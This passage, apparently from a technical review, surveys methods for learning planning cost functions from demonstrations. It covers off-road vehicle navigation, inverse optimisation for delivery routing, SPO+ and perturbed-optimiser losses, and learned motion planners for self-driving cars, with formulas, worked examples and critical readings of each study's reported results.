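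Wulfmeier and colleagues first tested the method on small artificial problems, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. It did about as well as the best existing methods on a standard benchmark and outperformed them on one with more complicated interactions between features.

### Pedestrian paths in Milton Keynes

The first large test took place in the town of Milton Keynes, England. For *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) had 13 people drive a modified golf cart along the town's walkways and cycle lanes over a year. They drove more than 120 km, which gave over 25,000 trajectories, each about 15 metres long. The network's input was a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each cell held the mean height of the laser returns, their variance, and whether the cell had been visible to the scanners.

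They compared three networks with the hand-made cost function their vehicles were using. The first measure was the modified Hausdorff distance, which averages the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other, does the same in the other direction, and takes the larger average. For the second, they set a cost threshold strict enough to reject every artificial path that hit an obstacle, then counted how many human-driven paths it also rejected.

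| Cost function | Distance from driven paths | Driven paths wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 0.284 | 44% |
| Plain network | 0.221 | 47% |
| Network with pooling | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 0.200 | 21% |

Pooling merges neighbouring cells, which helps where distant laser returns are sparse but loses exact positions. The multi-scale network runs a pooled branch beside one that keeps the positions. All three networks predicted the drivers' paths better than the hand-made cost function did, but only the multi-scale one was better at recognising passable ground. Wulfmeier and colleagues split overlapping trajectories randomly into training and test sets, so some test paths probably crossed ground that the networks had been trained on. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the networks would perform in new places than the number of trajectories suggests.

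Learning also partly compensated for a misaligned sensor. When one scanner's pitch was off by a degree, flat ground looked like an obstacle, and the hand-made cost function rejected 97% of the driven paths. The network, which could learn from the demonstrations that people drove over such ground, rejected 53%.

### Ground that no path crosses

When a network learns a cost map from demonstrations, a cell gets an error signal only if the demonstration or the planner visits it, whereas a network trained to label photographs gets one for every pixel. The planner mostly stays close to the demonstration. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) report in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* that the network estimates the cost of unvisited ground from its resemblance to visited ground, which leaves noise and false obstacles. Their learned maps also showed extra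 obstacles starting about 13 metres ahead, where the demonstrations ended. Only the planner had crossed the ground beyond that point, so training had raised the cost there. Levine and colleagues had attributed the weak results of MMPBoost to much the same problem.

Wulfmeier and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce a hand-made cost map, a task that gives an error at every cell, and only then trained it on demonstrations. This reduced the distance to the driven paths from 0.218 to 0.182, compared with 0.286 for the hand-made map. It also made the network better at rejecting collision paths. The hand-made map was based on the range of heights within each cell, so it blocked some drivable slopes and allowed paths over stairs. In the examples they show, the final network corrected both mistakes.

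The remedy brings back the hand-made cost function that learning was supposed to replace, but this seems a reasonable trade-off because a rough function is enough. Ratliff and colleagues made a similar suggestion for linear MMP in 2006, proposing to penalise the weights' distance from a prior guess.

### Sixteen networks and the worst quarter

A network can also be wrong about unfamiliar ground without giving any sign of it. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, trained 16 networks on about an hour of aggressive driving in an all-terrain vehicle. Where the networks disagree about a cell, the cost is uncertain. To turn 16 costs into one, they use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the costs above a chosen quantile:

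$$\text{CVaR}_\nu=\mathbb E\big[c \,\big|\, c\ge \text{VaR}_\nu\big],$$

where $\text{VaR}_\nu$ is the cost that a fraction $\nu$ of the networks stay below. Suppose 12 networks give a cell a cost of 1 and four give it 5, while all 16 give a second cell a cost of 2. Both cells have a mean cost of 2. With $\nu=0.75$, only the highest quarter counts, so the first cell costs 5 and the second still costs 2.

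They also replaced the dynamic programme with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many random sequences of steering and throttle and gives more weight to those with lower cost. They calculated the expected visits from the weighted trajectories. MPPI accounts for how the vehicle turns, which planning on a grid usually doesn't. It took 0.3 seconds per training example, compared with 0.9 and 2.0 seconds for two earlier systems.

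| Cost function | Distance from driven paths |
|---|---|
| Obstacle map from terrain height | 3.220 |
| Linear | 1.847 |
| Linear, with a sigmoid output | 1.955 |
| Neural network | 1.973 |
| Neural network, with a sigmoid output | 1.794 |

The headline gain of 44% is the difference between the first row and the last. Linear costs achieve a 43% gain, so nearly all of the improvement comes from learning the costs rather than from using a neural network. This is not very surprising, because the inputs were 12 hand-designed features per cell, such as slope and roughness.

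On a 1.6 km course, the vehicle needed 57% fewer interventions with the learned costs than with the obstacle map. An obstacle map treats tall grass much like a wall, so it was an easier baseline to beat than the cost function that engineers had tuned for years on Crusher. Changing the quantile visibly changed how the vehicle handled slopes and tall grass, so an operator can adjust its caution with a single setting.

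### Cost maps from overhead data

These networks cover 40 metres or less in any direction. For longer routes, recent systems learn costs from aerial data, as LEARCH did for Crusher. In *Trailblazer*, Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) feed a network terrain classes from satellite images, along with height, slope and laser intensity from aerial scans. The network's cost map goes into Neural A*, a version of A* that can pass errors back through its search steps. They trained the network on 4,000 simulated drives and then on GPS traces that the public had uploaded to OpenStreetMap.

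The loss compares the demonstrated path with every cell that A* examined, not just the path it returned. If the demonstration has 100 cells and A* examines 300 before returning exactly that path, the other 200 still count as errors. Training therefore favours costs that lead A* to the demonstrated path while examining few other cells. The system served as a global planner in field tests in North Carolina, but Viswanath and colleagues give no figures for its performance there.

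Their next system takes the planner out of training altogether. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, collected 1,130 km of driven GPS traces over about 1,244 square kilometres. A trace proves that its own cells were passable but says nothing about the rest. They therefore treat driven cells as positive examples and all others as unlabelled, and minimise

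$$\pi R_P^+ + \big|R_U^- - \pi R_P^-\big| .$$

$R_P^+$ is the average penalty for giving driven cells a low probability. $R_U^-$ and $R_P^-$ are the average penalties for giving a high probability to unlabelled cells and to driven cells, respectively. An estimated share $\pi$ of the unlabelled cells also belongs to good routes, and subtracting $\pi R_P^-$ from $R_U^-$ removes their contribution.

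Viswanath and colleagues give several reasons for not using a planner in training. Inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a planning problem at every step, and it assumes a model of the driver, but their traces come from unknown vehicles. Passing errors back through a planner also rules out most planners. This last objection applies to Trailblazer but not to MMP or LEARCH, which need only the planner's output.

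The discrete Fréchet distance between two paths is roughly the largest gap between two travellers who follow them while staying as close together as they can. On 356 held-out trajectories, it averaged 61 metres for the new map, 68 for a hand-designed map with weights tuned separately for each site, and 92 for Trailblazer. The new map was modestly better than the hand-designed one, but it used the same weights at every site.

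They also conclude from an ablation that driven paths alone are not enough. When trained only on paths, the map scored busy routes and little-used alternatives almost the same, with a gap of 0.019. Adding known roads, past traces, and targets computed from slope, height changes and laser intensity raised the gap to 0.200. But the network has separate outputs for the route and the terrain, and the path-only version trains only the route output. Its terrain map would be nearly uninformative whatever the paths contained, so the test doesn't show whether driven paths alone are enough.

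In field tests, a slow wheeled robot drove four routes with and without the global planner. With the planner, it travelled 5.5% farther than a human operator and needed two interventions, compared with 13.9% farther and 14 interventions without it. This is good evidence that an overhead map helps, but not that a learned map is better than a hand-made one, because no run used a hand-made map.

### TravSUITE

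*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of training signal. Its system keeps a three-dimensional map of the ground around the vehicle, 100 by 100 metres and 20 metres high, divided into small boxes called voxels. Each voxel stores heights from the laser scanner and visual features from large pretrained image networks. A single network converts the voxels into a view from above and predicts the terrain, the highest safe speed and the cost of every cell.

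The terrain prediction needs no human labels. After a drive, software merges the sensor data from before and after each moment into a fuller map, and the network is trained to predict that map from the data recorded up to that moment. This task, called inpainting, gives an error signal across much of the grid, including ground that was hidden at the time. It serves the same purpose as the hand-made cost map used by Wulfmeier and colleagues.

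Triest and colleagues recorded about four hours of expert driving at two sites and used roughly 60% of the main site for training. Each example is a 50-metre segment whose last point becomes the planner's goal. A fixed length works better than a fixed time because experts slow down on difficult ground, so fixed-time segments would be shortest in the hardest places. The planner minimises the summed cost of the cells along its path plus a penalty for ending away from the goal.

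The table gives the distance between planned and expert paths for several versions, on held-out ground at the main site and at the second site, which supplied no training data.

| Version | Main site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Joint network with inpainting | 1.394 | 1.399 |
| Same network without inpainting | 1.774 | 1.540 |
| Small network without inpainting | 1.525 | 1.496 |
| Separate cost network on inpainted maps | 1.304 | 1.385 |
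| Hand-designed formula on inpainted maps, tuned from demonstrations | 1.455 | 1.397 |

Inpainting reduced the joint network's error by 21% at the main site and 9% at the second. Without it, the large network did worse than the small one, which suggests that demonstrations alone can't train a network of that size. Predicting only the shape of the ground gave most of the benefit.

The case for a neural cost function is weaker because, at the second site, the hand-designed formula did as well as the joint network once its coefficients were learned from demonstrations. Triest and colleagues report only one value per version, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

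### One trajectory under a maximum entropy objective

TravSUITE's stated objective is maximum entropy, but Triest and colleagues compute the update with what they call a "LEARCH-like procedure". MPPI finds one optimised trajectory $\hat\tau$ under the current costs, and the gradient for the cost map is

$$SV(\tau^E)-SV(\hat\tau),$$

where $SV$ counts the visits to each cell and $\tau^E$ is the expert's trajectory. They spread each visit over the cells that the vehicle covers and scale each set of counts to sum to 1, much as Silver and colleagues did on Crusher.

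In the three-route example, the maximum entropy differences were between −2/3 and 2/3 when the routes tied at 6. If the planner happens to return A, the new differences are 1 for every road cell and −1 for every grass cell, before scaling. After one small step, D is the lowest-cost route, so the planner returns it and the differences are zero. Maximum entropy training would continue because A and B still have substantial probability, and MMP would continue because its loss gives A the lowest augmented cost until A's cost exceeds D's by 4.

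TravSUITE's update omits both the average over routes and the loss. Apart from the scaling, it is the perceptron update from Smith's formula, whose objective left all three routes tied when drivers split 60/40. That objective also has a useless minimum where the cost is zero everywhere. Training avoids this minimum only because the planner keeps returning paths that differ from the expert's.

The 2023 system was closer to real maximum entropy training because it averaged many weighted trajectories. The name of the objective is therefore a poor guide to how a neural system will treat mixed demonstrations. The number of trajectories in the update and whether the planner uses a loss matter more. Random sampling in MPPI may reduce the difference somewhat, since it can return different routes on different passes when their costs are nearly equal.

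### A snow-covered course

Triest and colleagues then drove four versions around a 1.4 km course in winter. The risk-aware version applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) to the range of costs the network predicts for each cell. It is more cautious at high speed than when the vehicle is barely moving.

| Version | Interventions | Of these, collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network without inpainting | 4 | 1 | 4.33 |
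| Joint network | 2 | 2 | 4.79 |
| Joint network, risk-aware | 1 | 0 | 4.49 |
| Hand-designed formula on inpainted maps | 1 | 1 | 5.23 |

According to the paper's abstract, inpainting and risk estimation together reduced navigation errors by 80%. That figure seems to come from adding the intervention and collision counts, which gives 5 for the small network and 1 for the risk-aware version. But the interventions already include the collisions, so the drop is from 4 to 1, or 75%. Each version was run only once, so either percentage could easily change with more runs. The hand-designed formula also needed only one intervention and was the fastest.

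The results at particular places are more informative. The trail had traffic cones on it, which did not appear in the training data. The joint network planned a path straight through them, and the hand-designed formula hardly distinguished them from the tall vegetation alongside. The risk-aware version steered around them. Elsewhere, the small network drove towards a goal through vegetation outside the camera's view and got stuck, while the versions with inpainting took the longer trail.

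### Costs that the vehicle measures itself

A rival approach needs no expert. The vehicle drives over varied ground, records slip, roughness or vibration, and trains a network to predict the measurement from the look and shape of the terrain. Singh, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *DGT-Map*, compare the distance a vehicle covers with the distance it was told to cover. If it falls short by a fraction $d$, the cost is

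$$1-e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \sigma=\tfrac13 .$$

Ground where a vehicle covers 4 metres instead of 5 gets a cost of 0.16, and ground where it covers half the distance gets 0.68. The costs depend on the vehicle and its heading, so a slope can have a low cost downhill and a high cost uphill. The cost maps described above, which are learned from demonstrations, can't represent this because they store one number per cell. In simulations with four different vehicles, the method had the highest or joint-highest success rate on every task. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported tests on real ground.

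Measurements can also reveal routes that no expert took. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026) point out that a demonstration shows only one branch of a fork, even when both are good. They extend the vehicle's experience across a satellite map and plan to goals in all directions, which yields both branches. This problem matters most for systems that predict a direction from an image. A cost function gives both branches similar costs if they look alike, and the planner chooses between them based on the goal.

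Demonstrations still supply information that a vehicle can't measure by driving. A vehicle has to get stuck to find out that a bog is impassable, while an expert goes round it. DGT-Map avoids part of this problem by using a separate obstacle map, for which engineers choose a steepness threshold. Measuring slip also doesn't show where a vehicle ought not to go. In Milton Keynes, the drivers kept off some grass that the cart could presumably have crossed and that looked much like the paths in the laser scans.

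The other gap is how to weigh bad ground against distance. Singh and colleagues multiply each measured cost $C$ by $1+\beta C$ before planning, and found by experiment that $\beta=150$ avoided bad ground without excessive detours. With that setting, doubling a measured cost from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly quadruples the cost used in planning. Someone still has to decide how much farther the vehicle should drive to avoid a given amount of slip, and an expert's detours are direct evidence of this.

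## 2017 to today: the same loss in inverse optimisation

Operations research, which uses mathematical optimisation to plan delivery routes, timetables and investments, has its own version of learning costs from decisions, called inverse optimisation. In *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) define it as finding costs, or sometimes constraints, that make given decisions optimal or nearly optimal. The decisions can be demonstrated paths, for example, with A* as the solver.

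Early work, such as Burton and Toint's 1992 study of shortest paths, required the observed decision to be exactly optimal. Of the costs that met this requirement, a common rule was to choose those closest to a prior guess. For linear programmes, Ahuja and Orlin showed in 2001 that duality turns this search into another linear programme, much as it makes MMP's quadratic programme compact. Exact optimality makes sense for a road authority that wants tolls to steer drivers onto a chosen route, but it is too strict for records of what drivers did, because a single set of costs may not explain them all. Newer work therefore uses a loss function to penalise departures from optimality.

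### The suboptimality loss and its zero-cost solution

A natural choice is the amount by which the demonstration $P_i$ costs more than the cheapest plan under the learned costs:

$$\ell_{\text{sub}}(c)=c(P_i)-\min_P c(P).$$

This is the suboptimality loss. It is the structured hinge loss without the loss term $l(P)$, so it is also the perceptron objective that left all three routes tied when drivers split 60/40. If every cost is zero, both terms are zero and the loss is at its minimum, whatever the expert did. MMP rules this out by requiring the demonstration to cost less than each alternative by a margin, which is impossible when every cost is zero.

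Without a margin, researchers usually fix the size of the weights. Requiring the weights to have length 1 makes the problem nonconvex. One way round this is to solve $2n$ linear programmes for $n$ weights, setting each weight in turn to 1 and then to −1 while keeping the others between −1 and 1. If the costs can't be negative, requiring them to sum to 1 is enough.

Fixing the size does not remove ties, though. In the three-route example, weights of 1 for road and 1.5 for grass still give all the routes the same cost, so every demonstration has a suboptimality loss of zero.

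### Adding the margin back

Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, proposed the augmented suboptimality loss:

$$\ell_{\text{aug}}(c)=c(P_i)-\min_P\big[c(P)-d(P_i,P)\big],$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two decisions. With $d$ in place of $l$, this is the structured hinge loss. They point out that their training problem is equivalent to MMP if $d$ counts differing entries, the features are linear in the decision and the penalty is on the Euclidean length of the weights. Their version also covers decisions with continuous parts, such as how much to buy.

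They reached the formula by a different route, from the geometry of the weights that fit the data. Each comparison between a demonstration and an alternative restricts the weights to one side of a boundary, on which the two plans tie. Together the comparisons leave a cone of consistent weights. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues choose the incenter, the direction in the cone whose smallest angle to any boundary is as large as possible. If $f_P$ is the summed features of plan $P$, the incenter is the direction of the shortest $w$ that satisfies

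$$w^\top(f_P-f_{P_i})\;\ge\;\|f_P-f_{P_i}\|\qquad\text{for every alternative } P \text{ to every demonstration } P_i.$$

These are MMP's constraints without slack, and the loss is the length of the feature difference. The margin therefore keeps the weights away from points where a small change in the data would reverse a choice.

For example, the driver's preference for ten cells of track over four of bush implies a bush weight of at least 1.5 times the distance weight. On another map, the same driver goes through four cells of bush to avoid twenty of track, so the ratio is at most 4. The incenter bisects the angle between these limits, at a ratio of 2.26. If the loss counts cells off the demonstrated route, as in MMP, the shortest weight vector that meets the margins has a ratio of 1.92, which also fits the driver's choices but does not bisect the angle.

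Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, proposed a different centre, the circumcenter, which minimises the largest angle to any consistent weight vector. It gives the best worst-case guarantee over the possible true costs, but it assumes the expert is always optimal. It is also intractable to compute in general, whereas the incenter requires only a quadratic programme.

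In simulations with six yes-or-no decisions and an optimal expert, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues found that the incenter recovered the true costs better than the circumcenter and took 98 seconds, while the circumcenter took 1,323. With ten decisions and noise in the expert's costs, the augmented loss did better than the plain suboptimality loss in almost the same computing time. This second result is the most direct evidence here that the margin helps, although the augmented version also had a small penalty on the weights. The true costs were random numbers, so Ratia and colleagues' objection to random rewards applies to these tests too.

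### Amazon's delivery routes

*Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) applied the augmented loss to data from a 2021 Amazon competition. Amazon released 6,112 routes by experienced drivers in five US metropolitan areas and asked teams to predict the order of stops on 3,072 others. The competition score measures how far a predicted sequence is from the driver's, so lower is better.

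Drivers usually finished one of Amazon's delivery zones before starting the next, so the researchers learned a cost for travelling between each pair of zones. The solver finds the cheapest tour of the day's zones, and a second search orders the stops. In training, the distance $d$ counts the legs that appear in one tour but not the other. Including it is equivalent to adding 1 to the cost of each leg the driver used and subtracting 1 from every other leg, so the same solver works for training and prediction. Negative costs are not a problem here, unlike in A*, because every tour of the same zones has the same number of legs, so adding a constant to every leg's cost can remove the negative values without changing which tour is cheapest.

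The general method scored 0.0535, which would have placed it 11th among the 48 finalists. A tailored version scored 0.0302, which would have placed it second. It mainly added hand-designed penalties, based on patterns in the zone codes, for leaving an area or region early and for jumping between dissimilar codes. The researchers also changed the training algorithm, but the penalties probably account for most of the gain. Tailoring improved the score by 44%, while using all the training routes instead of a fifth of them improved the tailored score by only about 10%. The ranking slightly overstates the method's performance, because the researchers computed it after the competition, when other teams had already described the same patterns.

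Training times for the largest depot give a useful test of approximate planning:

| Solver used in training | Share of routes | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, exact | 100% | 0.0302 | 78.1 |
| LKH-3, approximate | 100% | 0.0302 | 84.6 |
| OR-Tools, approximate | 100% | 0.0306 | 69.5 |
| Gurobi, exact | 20% | 0.0334 | 15.6 |
| OR-Tools, approximate | 20% | 0.0337 | 12.7 |

The approximate solvers barely worsened the results, but these tours had only 23 zones on average, so the solvers probably found near-optimal solutions most of the time. The learned costs also transfer less well than MMP's, because each applies to only one pair of zones. For zones missing from the training data, the method uses straight-line distance instead.

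### SPO+ and known costs

Sometimes the true costs come to light afterwards. A navigation service predicts travel times before a trip and can measure them later. The usual approach is to train the predictions by regression and then plan with them, but regression penalises every error, including errors that don't affect the route. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, instead measure the regret of the resulting decision. Let $\hat c$ be the predicted costs, $c$ the true ones, and $\hat P$ and $P^*$ the cheapest plans under each. The SPO loss is

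$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}=c(\hat P)-c(P^*).$$

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues observe that the suboptimality loss has the same form as the SPO loss with the roles exchanged. It measures the expert's plan under the learned costs, so it can be computed from a recorded path, whereas the SPO loss measures the planner's choice under the true costs and so requires them. The SPO loss is also hard to minimise, because it changes only when the chosen plan does. If every predicted cost is zero, all plans tie, and the loss is zero if the solver happens to pick the best one. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) describes an "unambiguous" version that handles ties, but still trains with SPO+, a convex substitute from Elmachtoub and Grigas.

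SPO+ is a structured hinge loss. Take $P^*$ as the demonstration, use $2\hat c$ as the learned cost, and let an alternative's loss be its true regret, $l(P)=c(P)-c(P^*)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
&2\hat c(P^*)-\min_P\Big[2\hat c(P)-\big(c(P)-c(P^*)\big)\Big]\\
&\qquad=\max_P\big[c(P)-2\hat c(P)\big]+2\hat c(P^*)-c(P^*)=\ell_{\text{SPO+}} .
\end{aligned}$$

Doubling the predictions doesn't change the cheapest plan, so the usual bound applies and SPO+ is never smaller than the SPO loss. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes and the coast road 30, but the predictions are 24 and 22. The planner takes the coast road, and its regret is 10 minutes. SPO+ is $48-\min(48,\,44-10)=14$. If the coast road had taken 21 minutes, the regret would be 1 and SPO+ would be 5. A loss that counts cells off the best route would give both mistakes the same penalty. In the sailing experiment, where a few wrong actions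 caused nearly all the damage, a regret-based loss would have given those actions far more weight.

The factor of two sets the scale of the predictions. The loss-augmented plan minimises $2\hat c-c$. If $\hat c$ equals the average true cost, $2\hat c-c$ is the mirror image of $c$ about that average. If costs are symmetric about their average, the mirrored costs are as likely as the real ones, so the demonstrated and augmented plans have the same visitation counts on average and the gradient is zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas used this to prove that SPO+ is consistent when the costs also have a continuous distribution. Grigas later bounded how much regret can remain when training gets close to the lowest SPO+ loss, in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021).

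Travel times are rarely symmetric, since a jam can add an hour but an empty road can't save one. Suppose the motorway always takes 20 minutes, while the coast road takes 19 on four days out of five and 40 on the fifth. The coast road averages 23.2 minutes, so a driver who can't foresee the jams should take the motorway. If $G$ is the predicted extra time on the coast road, the average SPO+ loss is

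$$0.8\max(0,\,2G+1)+0.2\max(0,\,20-2G),$$

which is lowest at $G=-0.5$. SPO+ therefore chooses the coast road, while ordinary regression predicts the average and chooses correctly. The benefit of SPO+ lies elsewhere, in cases where the model is too simple to predict all the costs well and has to choose which errors to make. In the shortest-path experiments of Elmachtoub and Grigas, a linear model trained with SPO+ even did better than random forests when the true relationship was highly nonlinear.

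SPO+ trains on true costs. In off-road driving, nobody can look up the true cost of driving through a bush, so someone would have to label it, whereas MMP can be trained on the demonstrated path alone.

### Smoothing a planner with noise

Maximum entropy training also needs only paths, but it has to average over all possible paths. A* cannot compute that average, and computing it is intractable for problems such as delivery tours. Work published in 2020 showed how to get a similar average from an ordinary solver.

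Blondel and colleagues defined a family of objectives called Fenchel-Young losses. For demonstrated visitation counts $\mu_i$ and a vector of costs $c$, they have the form

$$L_\Omega(c;\mu_i)=c^\top\mu_i+\Omega(\mu_i)-\min_{\mu}\big[c^\top\mu+\Omega(\mu)\big],$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all plans and mixtures of plans, and $\Omega$ is a convex function that favours some mixtures over others. If $\Omega$ is zero, this is the suboptimality loss. If it is the lowest negative entropy of any distribution over paths with those counts, this is the maximum entropy objective. When $\Omega$ is strongly convex, the gradient with respect to the costs is $\mu_i$ minus the counts that attain the minimum.

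Finding that minimum can be hard, so *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020), by Berthet and colleagues, replaces it with noise:

1. Add random noise to every cell of the cost map.
2. Run the ordinary planner and record its visitation counts.
3. Repeat with fresh noise and average the counts.
4. Subtract this average from the demonstrated counts and pass the difference back to the network that predicts the costs.

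The noise implicitly defines an $\Omega$ that nobody has to write down. As *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026), which applies the method to repair schedules for power networks, sets out, the expected difference is the exact gradient of the corresponding Fenchel-Young loss. Apart from a constant, that loss is

$$c^\top\mu_i-\mathbb E_Z\Big[\min_\mu\,(c+\varepsilon Z)^\top\mu\Big],$$

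where $Z$ is the noise and $\varepsilon$ its size. This is the suboptimality loss with the planner's minimum averaged over noisy maps. Zero costs are no longer automatically optimal, because the planner then follows the noise and its average path generally differs from the expert's.

The resulting probabilities differ from those of maximum entropy IRL because overlapping routes share noise. When all three routes in the earlier example cost 6, maximum entropy gives each a probability of one third. With independent Gaussian noise of equal size on each cell, the planner returns A and D with probability 3/8 each and B with probability 1/4. Route B shares half its cost with each of the others, so it is less often the cheapest. For the same reason, adding a near-copy of the coast road would barely change the total probability of taking the coast road.

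Longer routes also collect more noise. If each minute of driving has a standard deviation of 0.25, the model predicts that 19% of drivers will choose an 11-minute route over a separate 10-minute one, but 40% will choose a 121-minute route over a separate 120-minute one. Maximum entropy IRL predicts 27% in both cases.

Perturbed planning weakens the computational case for margins, since any solver that can train MMP can now train a probabilistic model too. MMP still needs only one plan per update, while perturbed planning averages several, although these can be computed in parallel. The noise can also make some costs negative, so a planner such as A* needs a floor on the noisy costs, which makes the gradient inexact.

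### Shortest paths on game maps

The standard benchmark for these methods uses 10,000 images of terrain from the video game Warcraft. A neural network takes an image and predicts the cost of each cell in a 12 by 12 grid. It is trained only on the shortest path between two opposite corners under hidden terrain costs. Berthet and colleagues compared their method with an earlier way of passing gradients through a solver and with a squared loss, but not with a margin method.

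*Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) reports 80.6% accuracy for the Fenchel-Young loss however many noisy maps each update uses, so a few planner calls are enough and more don't help. *Newton Losses* (2024) compares the loss with stochastic smoothing, which estimates gradients by observing how random changes to the costs affect the result. The Fenchel-Young loss did better with few samples and worse with many. Adding information about its curvature improved the Fenchel-Young loss by more than 2%.

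A solver that computes shortest paths about 5,000 times faster than the earlier implementation made such large samples practical, so how the two methods compare depends partly on the planner's speed. However, all the demonstrations are exact shortest paths, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how the methods would perform when trained on drivers who make mistakes or disagree.

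## 2019 to today: road driving and route recommendation at scale

Unlike the Warcraft maps, public roads have large numbers of drivers who make mistakes and choose differently from one another. Engineers have used such driving to learn cost functions for self-driving cars, which plan their next few seconds of steering and braking, and for navigation services, which plan whole trips.

### Costs that change with time

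In traffic, a patch of road may be free now and occupied two seconds later, so one cost map is not enough. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019) describes a network trained to output a cost volume, which is a stack of cost maps, one for each half-second of the next three seconds. The network takes laser scans and a detailed road map as input, and also learns to detect other vehicles and forecast their movements. A trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs at its position at each time step.

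Finding the cheapest trajectory that a car can physically drive is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The planner therefore samples many combinations of smooth curves and accelerations and picks the cheapest. Training also uses samples. Write $x_E^t$ for the human driver's position at time $t$ and $x_k^t$ for the position on sampled trajectory $k$. The loss for one example is

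$$\max_k\sum_t\max\big(0,\;c^t(x_E^t)-c^t(x_k^t)+d_k^t+\gamma_k^t\big).$$

The margin consists of $d_k^t$, the distance between the two positions, and $\gamma_k^t$, a constant penalty that applies when the sampled trajectory hits a vehicle or breaks a traffic rule at that moment. As in MMP, only the trajectory that violates the margin most counts toward the loss.

This loss compares the trajectories at each moment, whereas MMP's loss compares their totals. Suppose the human trajectory costs 5 and then 1, an alternative costs 2 and then 10, and the margin is 1 at each moment. The human trajectory's total cost is lower by 6, which exceeds the required 2, so MMP's loss would be zero. The loss here is $5-2+1=4$, because the human position costs more at the first moment. Zeng and colleagues chose this form to stop a single moment from dominating the loss, but it penalises costs under which a driver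 accepts a poor position now for a better one later.

### What sampling does to the guarantee

MMP's hinge loss bounds the real loss because training searches all plans for the one that most violates the margin, and because the planner could have chosen the demonstration. Sampling removes both conditions. If one random trajectory in 10,000 follows a dangerous path with a low cost, a set of 1,000 samples includes one only about one time in ten, so most training steps would leave that path's cost unchanged.

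The human trajectory is also unlikely to be among the planner's samples. Suppose it has a cost of 3, and the lowest-cost sample has a cost of 8 and lies 2 metres away. The violation is $3-8+2=-3$, so the hinge loss is zero, but the planned trajectory is 2 metres from the human one. Denser sampling reduces both problems, but a training loss of zero no longer proves that the planner imitates the driver.

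Evidence for these planners therefore has to come from tests. Zeng and colleagues used 6,500 recorded scenarios from several North American cities, 1,000 of them for testing. The table gives results at three seconds into the planned trajectory. A collision means the planned trajectory overlapped another vehicle's recorded position.

| Planner | Distance from human trajectory (m) | Collisions | Solid yellow lines crossed |
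|---|---|---|---|
| Network given only the car's past motion | 2.03 | 1.81% | 6.73% |
| Direct imitation | 1.92 | 1.72% | 5.38% |
| Rule for following the car ahead | 2.80 | 2.39% | 0.64% |
| Sampled trajectories, hand-set costs | 2.99 | 2.21% | 5.02% |
| Sampled trajectories, learned cost volume | 2.35 | 0.78% | 2.99% |

Direct imitation came closest to the human trajectories but collided more than twice as often as planning with the learned cost volume. The hand-set costs are a weak baseline because they had just one value for road, one for detected objects and one for everything else.

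Without the traffic penalty, the learned planner's collision rate was 1.40%, so the penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over direct imitation. The penalty supplies information about how bad the alternatives are, which a human driver's trajectory alone does not show.

### One set of costs for two planning stages

Self-driving software often chooses a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, in one module and computes a smooth trajectory in another. If the modules use different cost functions, a change to one can make the other perform worse. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019) gives both modules the same cost function, a weighted sum of 30 terms covering factors such as obstacles, following distance, speed limits and jerk. The behaviour module samples trajectories for staying in lane and for changing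 left or right, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The trajectory module then adjusts steering and acceleration continuously to lower that cost further.

Their training objective is

$$\frac{\lambda_w}{2}\|w\|^2+\lambda_M L_M+\lambda_I L_I .$$

$L_M$ is the structured hinge loss. Its margin grows with the distance from the human trajectory and includes fixed amounts for a different manoeuvre or an undesirable outcome. In practice, Sadat and colleagues average the gradient over the several trajectories that violate the margin most. $L_I$ is the squared distance between the final trajectory and the human one. They backpropagate its gradient through the last few steps of the trajectory stage, which is differentiable, unlike the choice of the lowest-cost sample. They keep the weights positive with exponentiated gradient descent, the method that inspired LEARCH's exponentiated costs.

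They trained on 12,000 recordings of careful driving and measured how far planned trajectories were from human ones on 1,600 others. They used a separate set of 5,500 difficult scenarios to measure how often the planned car overlapped with an obstacle. The table gives results at three seconds for their most detailed model, which has separate weights for each manoeuvre and time step, 1,890 in all.

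| Version | Distance (m) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stage, margin training | 1.750 | 1.130% |
| Trajectory stage added when planning | 1.501 | 0.936% |
| Imitation loss added in training | 1.495 | 0.826% |

The imitation loss hardly changed the distance, and the drop in overlap was only about six scenarios. Margin training on the behaviour stage had already produced weights that worked for both stages. A simpler planner that considered only movement along the lane overlapped in 3.23% of scenarios, but it also used margin training, so the study does not compare margins with likelihood.

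Both studies tested plans against recordings, in which other drivers cannot react and the car never has to recover from its own earlier errors. The collision rates are useful for comparing planners but don't predict how often a car would crash.

### From margins to simulator scores

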